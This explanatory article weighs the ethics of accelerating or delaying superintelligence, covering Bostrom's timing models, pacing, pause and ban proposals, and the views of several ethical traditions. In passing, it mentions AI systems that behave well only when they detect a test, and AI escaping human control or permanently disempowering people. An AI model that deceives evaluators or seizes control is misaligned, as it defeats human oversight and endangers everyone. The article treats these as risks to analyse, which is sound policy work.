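# The Ethics of Speeding Up or Delaying AI: Consequentialist, Kantian, Virtue, Justice and Risk-Ethics Assessments

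## What it means to speed up or delay AI, and the five ethical traditions

The ethics of AI timing is the study of how fast people ought to develop and use more capable artificial intelligence. It draws on moral philosophy and technology policy, and most of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such systems might cure most diseases, but they might also escape human control and kill many people, perhaps everyone. People who agree on the odds of each outcome can still disagree about the right speed because they differ on what makes a decision right.

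Three positions on the pace of AI development stood out in 2026. In February the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive would often do best if developers moved quickly to the necessary capability and then paused briefly before full deployment. In September Dario Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, although he runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed the same month by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would outlaw superintelligence permanently. Bostrom and Amodei agree that extra time does the most good late in development, when researchers have strong systems to study.

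### Four things that can go faster or slower

Acceleration is any choice that makes more capable AI arrive or enter use sooner than it otherwise would, and delay is any choice that makes it do so later. Both definitions apply whatever the motive. Bostrom points out that chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would probably each slow AI a little, though people mostly argue about them on other grounds.

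"Arrive or enter use" covers several activities. Capability research is the search for better methods of building AI. Training is the long computation that produces a particular model from a method and a large amount of data. Deployment is the developer's decision to let people use that model, and adoption is the much more diffuse process in which hospitals, firms and schools rebuild their work around it. A policy can slow one of these without slowing the others. Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and everybody could still use today's chatbots and find new uses for them.

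In late November, for example, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. It had released new products in September and again earlier in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the steady releases as a sign that the delay is a small sacrifice for the company. That may be right, but anyone who fears the next model more than the current one should want both the delay and the releases. The newsletter's stronger objection is that no outsider can check the dates.

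Two proposals can even share the word "pause" and stop opposite ends of the process. Bostrom would hurry the research and hold back deployment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans, includes a temporary pause under which companies would spend all their computing power on serving customers, so that none remained for training. Deployment would continue at full tilt. (The pause would leak somewhat, because companies could stockpile data for later training and engineers would go on making the existing models cheaper to run.)

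The wish to speed up some AI while slowing the rest is most natural in medicine. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for compulsory outside testing of frontier models, with government power to block dangerous ones, and for faster drug regulation. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he wants agencies to prepare now to accept AI simulation in place of some slow experiments. Faster approval matters to Bostrom's case for haste. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, partly because clinical trials take so long, but he concedes that effective anti-ageing therapies would justify a much longer wait. On his account, then, faster medical progress would reduce the harm of delaying general AI. It is less clear how far medical AI can be separated from general AI, since the best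 medical AI may turn out to be the general system that people wanted to slow.

### Pacing, pauses and moratoriums

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Rodriguez describes two ways to do it. Under a checkpoint system, a company builds freely until a model shows a dangerous capability, and then must prove that it can control the model before making it stronger. Under a speed limit, the government caps something measurable from the start, such as the computing power used to train one model. Checkpoints cause little delay if the safety evidence is good, but they depend entirely on tests that can distinguish a safe model from one that merely behaves well when it detects a test. Speed limits need no such test, but computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and better algorithms can produce more capable models with the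 same chips.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or deployment, with a stated end date or a condition for resuming. AI Futures Project counts a pause as one form of pacing, but the two terms are worth keeping separate because some people favour one and reject the other. Amodei (2026), for example, argues for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

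A moratorium is a legally enforced stop that is long or open-ended. In a 2023 open letter, which a draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) reproduces in part, the signatories asked AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards, which might take a year or never happen.

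A ban is the extreme form of moratorium, one with no planned end. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly what Bostrom wants developers to reach quickly. Anyone weighing a ban should first check which systems it covers.

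### Who is choosing

A company, a government and humanity acting together have different options, so they may well have different duties.

A company controls only its own work. If it leads the field, it can use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself once a competitor catches up. That also means the pause would be short, since he puts present leads at a small number of months. Rodriguez adds that a company that stops for a month now falls about a month behind, but the same pause could put it several months behind if a rival's AI were doing all of the rival's research.

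A government can bind every firm on its territory, so firms need not fear losing to domestic rivals, though they may still fear losing to foreign ones. Government action also involves coercion, which brings the dangers Bostrom lists, including AI work moving into the military and a halt that lasts longer than needed.

Humanity as a whole has no rival, so the most common excuse for haste, that a rival might get there first, doesn't apply to it. But humanity also has no ordinary decision-maker. It would have to act through treaties, inspectors and penalties, and Bostrom worries that strict global enforcement could lead to permanent abandonment of the technology or even to totalitarian control. Someone can consistently hold that humanity ought to wait, that the United States ought to seek a treaty, and that a careful company ought to keep building in the meantime, though whether that combination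 is principled or merely convenient is one of the harder questions in the subject.

### Five traditions

Philosophers usually divide moral theories into consequentialist, duty-based and virtue ethics. In a common example of how they differ, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that sends it towards one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a consequentialist who pulls the switch because one death is a better outcome than five, a duty ethicist who worries about deliberately killing an innocent person, and a virtue ethicist who asks what a courageous, compassionate or wise person would do. Writers on distributive justice and on risk have developed their own questions, which matter at least as much for AI.

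Consequentialists judge an act by comparing its outcomes with those of the alternatives. In the usual versions of the view, deaths that a delay allows count as much as deaths that a launch causes, which is why consequentialists writing about AI put so much emphasis on the toll of ordinary disease.

Duty-based ethicists start with what people owe one another. Immanuel Kant told people to examine their maxim, the principle they act on, which includes both the act and its purpose. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) states in modern terms that the principle must apply coherently to everyone in a similar situation, and that some acts stay forbidden whatever they would achieve. Duty-based ethics also gives great weight to consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and a reader replying under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the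 forum LessWrong objected that this leaves out the patient's own preferences. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement however good the odds are. But people also have duties to help the sick, so an appeal to duty does not automatically favour waiting.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, focuses on what a person of good character would do in this position. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) calls for engineers to be honest about what their models can do, humble about what they do not know, and prudent in foreseeing risks. These virtues seem to favor going slowly, but courage and compassion can favor speed, since it is hard to admire a researcher who could relieve great suffering and delays without good reason.

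Theorists of distributive justice ask who gains and who bears the burdens, even when the total benefit looks good. As *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recounts, Aristotle separated the fair sharing of wealth, honour and opportunity from the correction of wrongful gains and losses, and in the twentieth century John Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The date when superintelligence arrives also affects who receives its benefits and who faces its dangers. An 80-year-old with a failing heart has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy child does. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, must decide which person is worse off.

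Risk ethicists ask what chances of harm people may impose on others, and with whose permission. Imposing a risk means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who races past a school and hits nobody has still put the children at risk. AI Futures Project suggests a legal limit of about 1% existential risk per company per month, and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Per hour, the AI limit is about 14,000 times looser, and the accident would be far worse. The group calls its own figure "enormously high" but offers it because it estimates that unrestrained development is riskier still. A consequentialist may find that reason sufficient. A risk ethicist may answer that a worse alternative does not give a company permission to impose this risk. Some people take a simpler position, close to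 the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against grave harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. Sanders told the Senate in December that he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

The five traditions overlap. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the virtue, duty and consequence approaches as complementary, and justice and risk are perhaps better seen as problems that every moral theory has to handle. A consequentialist can value fairness for its effects, and a Kantian who has a duty to help the sick needs to know which policy would help them. No tradition favours speed or delay by definition. In Bostrom's consequentialist model, for example, the best choice is to launch at once on some assumptions, to wait for years on others, and never to launch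 if the danger is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing.

### Expected value, and whose loss counts

The outcome of launching superintelligence on any given date is uncertain, so even a strict consequentialist needs a way to compare gambles. The standard method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For AI timing, the central inputs are the catastrophe probability (the chance that launching superintelligence at a given time kills everyone) and background mortality (the rate at which people die of ordinary causes while superintelligence is not in use). Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

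In a hypothetical world of 1,000 people, launching AI today has a 20% probability of catastrophe, and a successful launch ends ordinary deaths. Launching now gives 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 expected survivors. If the launch is delayed by a year, 20 people die during the wait, a rate set well above the real one to keep the arithmetic visible. If safety work in that year cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15%, waiting gives 0.85 × 980 = 833 expected survivors. If it cuts the probability only to 19%, waiting gives about 794. Waiting therefore gives more expected survivors than launching now only if the year's safety work cuts the probability below about 18.4%.

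In a count of present lives, a 20% chance that all 1,000 people die is equivalent to a policy that is certain to kill 200 of them, because the expected number of survivors is the same. Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability can stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Many people would find the certain killing of 200 much harder to accept, for reasons of duty or justice. Others would think the gamble worse, because only the gamble could cause human extinction.

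That last thought is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The term covers more than catastrophe probability does, since an AI that permanently took control but left people alive would also count. Figures for "AI risk" often differ partly because they cover different events. AI Futures Project's 1% includes permanent disempowerment, whereas Bostrom's probability covers only deaths.

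How much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which in this debate means people who already exist. If the 1,000 die out, the loss is then 1,000 lives, and a person who dies during a delay loses everything that a successful launch would have brought them. On an impersonal view, the welfare of all who might ever live counts, including people whose existence depends on present choices. The loss from extinction then includes every later generation, and a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal view for future work. In 2003 he took the impersonal view and showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

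## Consequentialism for people alive today

The best-known consequentialist case for an early launch is based only on what would give people who already exist the longest and best lives. Bostrom makes the case in stages, starting with a yes-or-no choice and adding one complication at a time. The early stages are simple enough to check by hand, and they are worth checking because some of the results are much less robust than others.

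### The surgery analogy and the go/no-go model

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI often use, because somebody who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed, and nobody alive has that option. Whether and when to operate depends on how much the patient fears risk, how much they care about distant years, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available, and Bostrom's models include a counterpart to each of these factors.

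The analogy also explains Bostrom's answer to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban. He replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. This is true of each person now alive, but not of the species. The surgery analogy misses this difference, because a patient's death leaves the rest of the world largely unchanged.

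The first model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A person with that risk for ever would live another 1,400 years on average, until an accident or something similar killed them. If x is the catastrophe probability, launching raises life expectancy when

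(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the highest justifiable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, that limit would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure gets the most attention, but it compares launching today with never launching at all, and hardly anyone faces exactly that choice.

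### Choosing a launch date

Bostrom next considers delaying the launch while safety work continues. People die at a constant rate of m₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the share is 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. In continuous form, the risk at time t is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.105 for a 10% share.

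The best date comes from comparing a launch now with a launch slightly later. It helps to measure everything as a fraction of the prize, the 1,400 years. Waiting has two benefits. The risk falls at the rate rp, and people live through some ordinary time, which is worth m₁ of the prize per year. The cost is that people die at the rate m₀ before the launch, and each of them loses a (1 − p) chance of the prize. Waiting therefore pays as long as

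rp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the launch rule. One should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower. The wait is (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*) years. For a starting risk of 50%, the rule gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk is down to | Best wait | Chance that a person alive now lives to see a successful launch |
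|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 31.8% | 8.8 years | 55% |
| 7.5% | 23.6% | 9.6 years | 60% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 64% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years | 75% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 88% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 95% |

If work reduces the risk by 1% a year, waiting does more harm than good. The first year's work lowers the risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch. At 10% a year, the first year's work lowers the risk by five points, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Although about a fifth of people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait, average remaining life would rise from 700 years to about 910. At 50% a year, the risk falls so quickly that a four-year wait is enough.

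The longest waits are in the middle of the table, because people have little reason to wait when safety progress is very slow and don't need to wait long when it is very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait peaks at just under ten years when safety work removes about 7.5% of the risk each year, and no wait is justified if the figure is below about 2.3%. The wait also depends heavily on the starting risk. A starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of only eight months if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, while a starting risk of 99% justifies more than 35 years if it removes 1%.

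All of these launches are dangerous by ordinary standards. In the 10% case, the rule favours launching when the chance that everyone dies is still nearly one in five, because after that point the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the safety gained.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

The calculation so far has valued a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a decade from now is worth about 75% as much as a year now, and one a century from now about 5% as much. Discounting reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33 and the ordinary 40 years to 18, which alone lowers the go/no-go limit from 97% to about 44%.

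It also lengthens the waits, since r in the denominator of the launch rule becomes r + 0.03. Bostrom describes some borderline cases as moving from immediate launch to "wait a bit", but by his formula, a 50% starting risk with 1% yearly progress moves from immediate launch to a wait of 29 years.

The prospect of a better life after a successful launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If life would then be twice as good as it is now, people lose more by postponing it. Without discounting, the effect is small, because 1,400 years are already worth so much more than 40 that doubling their value hardly changes the comparison. With discounting, the effect is larger and can even make discounting favor an earlier launch instead of a later one. An impatient person who expects only a longer life wants to protect the next few decades, but if they expect a far better life, they want it to start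 soon.

Bostrom's third adjustment is for diminishing value. Ten more years may matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. He uses a standard curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life, rather than 35 times. This makes people more cautious, because death would take away their most valuable years.

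For a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the adjustments work out as follows:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

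Even if the improvement in quality were unlimited, it would still be best to wait about 3.6 years in this case. Once the benefit is large enough, the main aim is to survive to receive it, and both a reckless launch and a long delay make that less likely.

The curve for diminishing value is perhaps the most questionable adjustment. A person who valued life this way would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 2.6 times their remaining lifespan, so someone with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of dying now for a 50% chance of living 102 more years. Some people might take that bet, but many would not, and a steeper curve would give longer waits. Using estimates based on people's views about ordinary lifespans to value lives of a thousand years is also a big step.

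### Moving quickly, then pausing

The basic timing model treats a year of safety work as equally productive whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks this is wrong, so his two-phase model drops the assumption. In the first phase, nobody has built human-level AI (AGI), so researchers must study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. In the second phase, the system exists but its developers have not deployed it widely, so researchers can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in safety work.

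Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and after that only slow gains from fundamental research. The launch rule still applies, but r changes from stage to stage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 50% when the system first exists. Safety work then cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 90% a year for six months, 50% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. The risk falls to about 16% after six months and 8% after eighteen. Under the rule, the launch should come at eighteen months, because once progress slows to 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 32%. If progress had been 5% a year from the start, the rule would have meant waiting 8.8 years and launching at a risk of 32%.

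This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right about the burst, speeding up the first phase can even make sense. In the invented example, an extra year of early work at 5% progress would lower the final risk from 7.9% to 7.5%, but 2.5% of people would die during that year. Bostrom finds that when a decision-maker can choose the length of both the first phase and the pause, the best plan in many scenarios is to reach AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive.

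This result assumes that late safety work is much more productive than early work, and that someone will be able and willing to pause after the first phase. If a race or a loss of control prevents the pause, a decision-maker who hurried through the first phase has given up early safety work without getting the later safety work in return. Bostrom acknowledges that pauses are hard to carry out and lists many ways a badly designed one could backfire.

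He also considers a version of the model with testing, in which nobody knows the starting risk. It could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so very dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass. A pass at the outset would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The sensible plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. Such tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, though, and the model leaves out systems that behave well only when they detect a test.

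### How much depends on a very long life

One might suspect that the 1,400-year figure drives everything, and that a million years would make haste compulsory. In fact the timing results barely change when the figure goes up. They change a lot when it goes down. These are the best waits for a starting risk of 50%, without discounting:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | 1% yearly progress | 10% yearly progress | 50% yearly progress |
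|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 74 years | 19.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 100 years | 15.5 years | 13.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 200 years | none | 11.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,400 years | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000,000 years | none | 9.1 years | 3.8 years |

The conclusion therefore depends on whether superintelligence would defeat ageing, and soon enough for people now alive. If it added only a couple of decades, as the best medicine of the past century did, someone facing slow safety progress should wait most of a lifetime for it. The first column has the dramatic results, and it is where critics and enthusiasts are most likely to mistake a disagreement about biology for one about ethics.

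Everyone in these models also gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the go/no-go limit would fall from 97% to 77%.

A less obvious assumption leads Bostrom's model to overstate the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. To combine a constant death rate with an average of 40 remaining years of life, the model has 2.5% of people die every year. The real figure is about 0.75%, since some 62 million of roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. It is lower because most people now alive are young enough that their main risk of dying is decades away. If the death rate stayed at 0.75%, the best wait in the 10% case would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. But today's population will die faster as it ages, so under the model's other assumptions the best wait is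 somewhere between those two figures.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to extend life. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait carries today. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he estimates almost everything else. He has replied that progress on longevity has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be one more reason to place any pause late. Critics also raise cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing preservation methods work, but hardly anybody signs up.

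The last assumption is about what failure would be like. Bostrom points out that misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction. But some survivable outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to an AI or to the people who control it, and this possibility lowers the tolerable probability of misalignment. If every failure led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the go/no-go limit would be about 49%.

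### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%

Bostrom's catastrophe probability can also be read as the expected share of people killed, so critics have asked about a treatment that would give 1,400 years of life to 3% of people and kill everyone else. Average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the treatment passes the go/no-go test. Yet nearly everyone would call it an atrocity, and few would change their minds if the survivors were chosen by a fair lottery.

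The critics add that the atrocity leaves survivors who can have children, so anyone who rejects it and cares even slightly about humanity's survival should also reject a 97% risk of killing everyone, which is worse. The problem remains at lower risks. With a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. The expected death toll is then the same as from killing almost a third of the people alive at the time.

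Bostrom answered this objection in an online discussion of the paper. He said the go/no-go model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise if the risk were below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said the paper includes later models because the first leaves so much out. He added that killing people might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the outcomes were the same. A lottery also gives people equal chances but radically unequal results, which bothers some egalitarians.

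The first reply is fair to the paper but does not refute the 32% case. The second is probably the most persuasive, but it comes from outside consequentialism. It relies on a moral difference between killing people and allowing them to die, and a company that launches superintelligence is doing something to everyone, which looks different from standing aside while technology advances. A consequentialist who counts equality as a good can give the reply about equality, but it implies that everyone dying is better in one respect than a few surviving, and most people who value equality don't want it achieved that way.

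A consequentialist who gives no weight to humanity's continued existence can consistently reject this objection, saying that the two bargains are equivalent and that horror at the lottery is a poor guide when the numbers are this large. Few people seem to hold this position.

### What people want besides long lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper's models measure how long and how well people live but largely ignore what they want. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. A defender could reply that people are confused and that their real interests match the models. Häggström calls that paternalism, which he is unwilling to accept in a gamble with everyone's life.

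In the basic timing model, his example of an immediate launch at 95% risk is best only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year, which is effectively no progress. His claim about ordinary people is also only a guess. But his argument doesn't depend on the extreme case, since the models often favour launching at risks of 15% to 30%, and it is hard to believe that most people would agree to those.

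Bostrom concludes that people's concerns for each other may roughly cancel out, since an old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and the grandchild might want an earlier one for the grandparent's. But this covers only love between people who are already alive. Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that the analysis therefore leaves out his concern. It also leaves out a parent's wish for grandchildren and anyone's wish that humanity continue after they die. These are preferences of existing people, so a consequentialist who wants to satisfy preferences has to count them even if people who may never exist count for nothing.

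Suppose that, in the case with 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%. But 39% of people now alive would die before the launch, instead of 21%. Someone with a dying parent may find those additional deaths harder to accept than someone with a small child.

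Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already found a gap of this kind. Risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger ones. Spreading safety techniques might therefore sometimes increase the overall danger, because a technique that makes a launch a little safer could bring the risk down to a level that a selfish developer will accept but humanity should not.

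The evidence on how strongly people care about humanity's future is mixed. Governments plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change. Bostrom replies that they spend far more on the present population and leave their successors with large debts, so concern for existing citizens describes their behaviour better than concern for everyone who might ever live. He is probably right about that. But the paper's standard is stricter than a preference for the living, because it gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths involved. Very few politicians would say that human extinction was fine if everyone alive got a good life first.

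In a *Wired* interview, the journalist Steven Levy pointed out to Bostrom that in the extinction scenario nobody else is ever born. Bostrom replied that he had "obviously been very concerned with that" but was asking a different question in this paper. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes the exchange. He has been more explicit with other critics that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a party in a parliament of moral theories, and that working out what each theory implies is a reasonable way to make progress.

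Häggström anticipated something like this and was not satisfied. He thinks the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then disown it as a mere calculation. A thinker is responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first, especially if the second may come too late. Bostrom has conceded to another critic that people may well quote the paper carelessly. Häggström's criticism has some force, because the paper makes some claims about superintelligence, such as the one about surgery, without conditions. Still, the paper contains several warnings against reading it as a recommendation to launch. Its subtitle limits its scope to "existing people", and Bostrom says in it that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself.

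Häggström also objects that the paper does not address consent. He accepts that requiring the agreement of every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar point that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. This is a good defence of the analysis, but it does not entitle a developer to proceed against the wishes of people who have considered the analysis and refused.

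In an interview for Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, Bostrom said that aligning AI with human values was far from a solved problem and that the risk remained considerable. He also found some things better than he might have feared. AI systems close to human level had arrived gradually and understood human concepts, so people had more time to take superintelligence seriously than a sudden discovery would have allowed. Although the world was not especially peaceful, he thought it a better setting for developing superintelligence than it had been during the world wars or the Cold War. If he is right, a long delay risks a launch in a more hostile world, a danger that the simple timing model leaves out.

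## Consequentialism that counts future generations

The present-person models change completely once people not yet born also count, since they may vastly outnumber those alive today. The best-known argument from this impersonal view favours safety over speed almost without limit, although one might expect every year of delay to look like a disaster because so many future people would miss out.

### Astronomical waste

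The argument starts with the potential lives lost by settling space late, which Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If future people were instead simulated on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Assuming that these lives would be worth living, settling space one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity.

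But stars burn for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total in expected value, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should care about safety first, and about speed only when safety is not at stake.

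If the probability of catastrophe is p and the future lasts T years, waiting a year is worthwhile when that year's safety work cuts p by more than (1 − p)/T. With a 20% risk and a billion-year future, the threshold is 0.8 billionths. In the earlier example, where 1,000 people counted only their own lives, a year's work had to cut the same 20% risk by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 20 million times as much.

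(Many later writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes. Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

The conclusion requires the impersonal view but not strict utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, noble character or artistic achievement can also reach it if they think that more of these things is better and that value in the distant future counts for nearly as much as value now. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people must survive long enough to benefit.

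### What it means to bring progress forward

A year's delay reduces the value of the future by a billionth only if the future ends on a fixed date, for example when the stars burn out. The philosopher Toby Ord has examined what happens otherwise. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), he considers shifting the whole curve a year to the left, so that advances in science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all come a year early.

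Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, for a total of 15. Advancing progress by a year skips the year worth 1. If the end date is fixed, people get a second year worth 5, and the total rises to 19. If progress itself causes the end, for example through the invention of a weapon that soon destroys humanity, the end also comes a year early. People then reach the better years sooner but lose the year worth 1, so the total falls to 14.

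Ord argues that histories of rising living standards cannot show that faster progress is good overall, because they leave out how humanity ends. He is not arguing that progress is bad. His point further weakens the case for speeding up AI. Delaying all progress loses a tiny fraction of the future if humanity's end date is fixed, and loses nothing if the end depends on how far technology has advanced. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely.

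Real policies rarely advance everything at once, though. Advancing some kinds of progress relative to others can have a much larger effect, because it can change how long humanity lasts. Ord mentions moral and institutional progress as candidates for speeding up. He also draws the awkward inference that if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some parts would help, advancing the remaining parts must be worse than it looked.

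### When to stop waiting

Waiting until the risk is practically zero, as the argument so far seems to recommend, also carries a risk of extinction. Nuclear war or an engineered plague could wipe out humanity during the wait, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. Binder's 2021 model compares these dangers. It assumes that a successful launch secures humanity's future, that a failed one ends it, and that the value of anything before the launch is negligible by comparison.

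The chance of a good outcome is then the chance that humanity survives until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting lowers the first chance and raises the second. It is right to wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success exceeds the yearly background risk of extinction. If a year's work raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, waiting is right unless the background risk exceeds about 2.5% a year.

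If safety work removes risk at a continuous rate r and the background extinction rate is λ, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r). This is Bostrom's launch rule with humanity's extinction rate in place of the ordinary death rate (and no danger after a successful launch). Since people die all the time and species rarely do, the recommended waits are much longer. For a 50% starting risk and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they are:

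| Background extinction risk | Launch once risk is down to | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.001% | 102 years | 99.99% |

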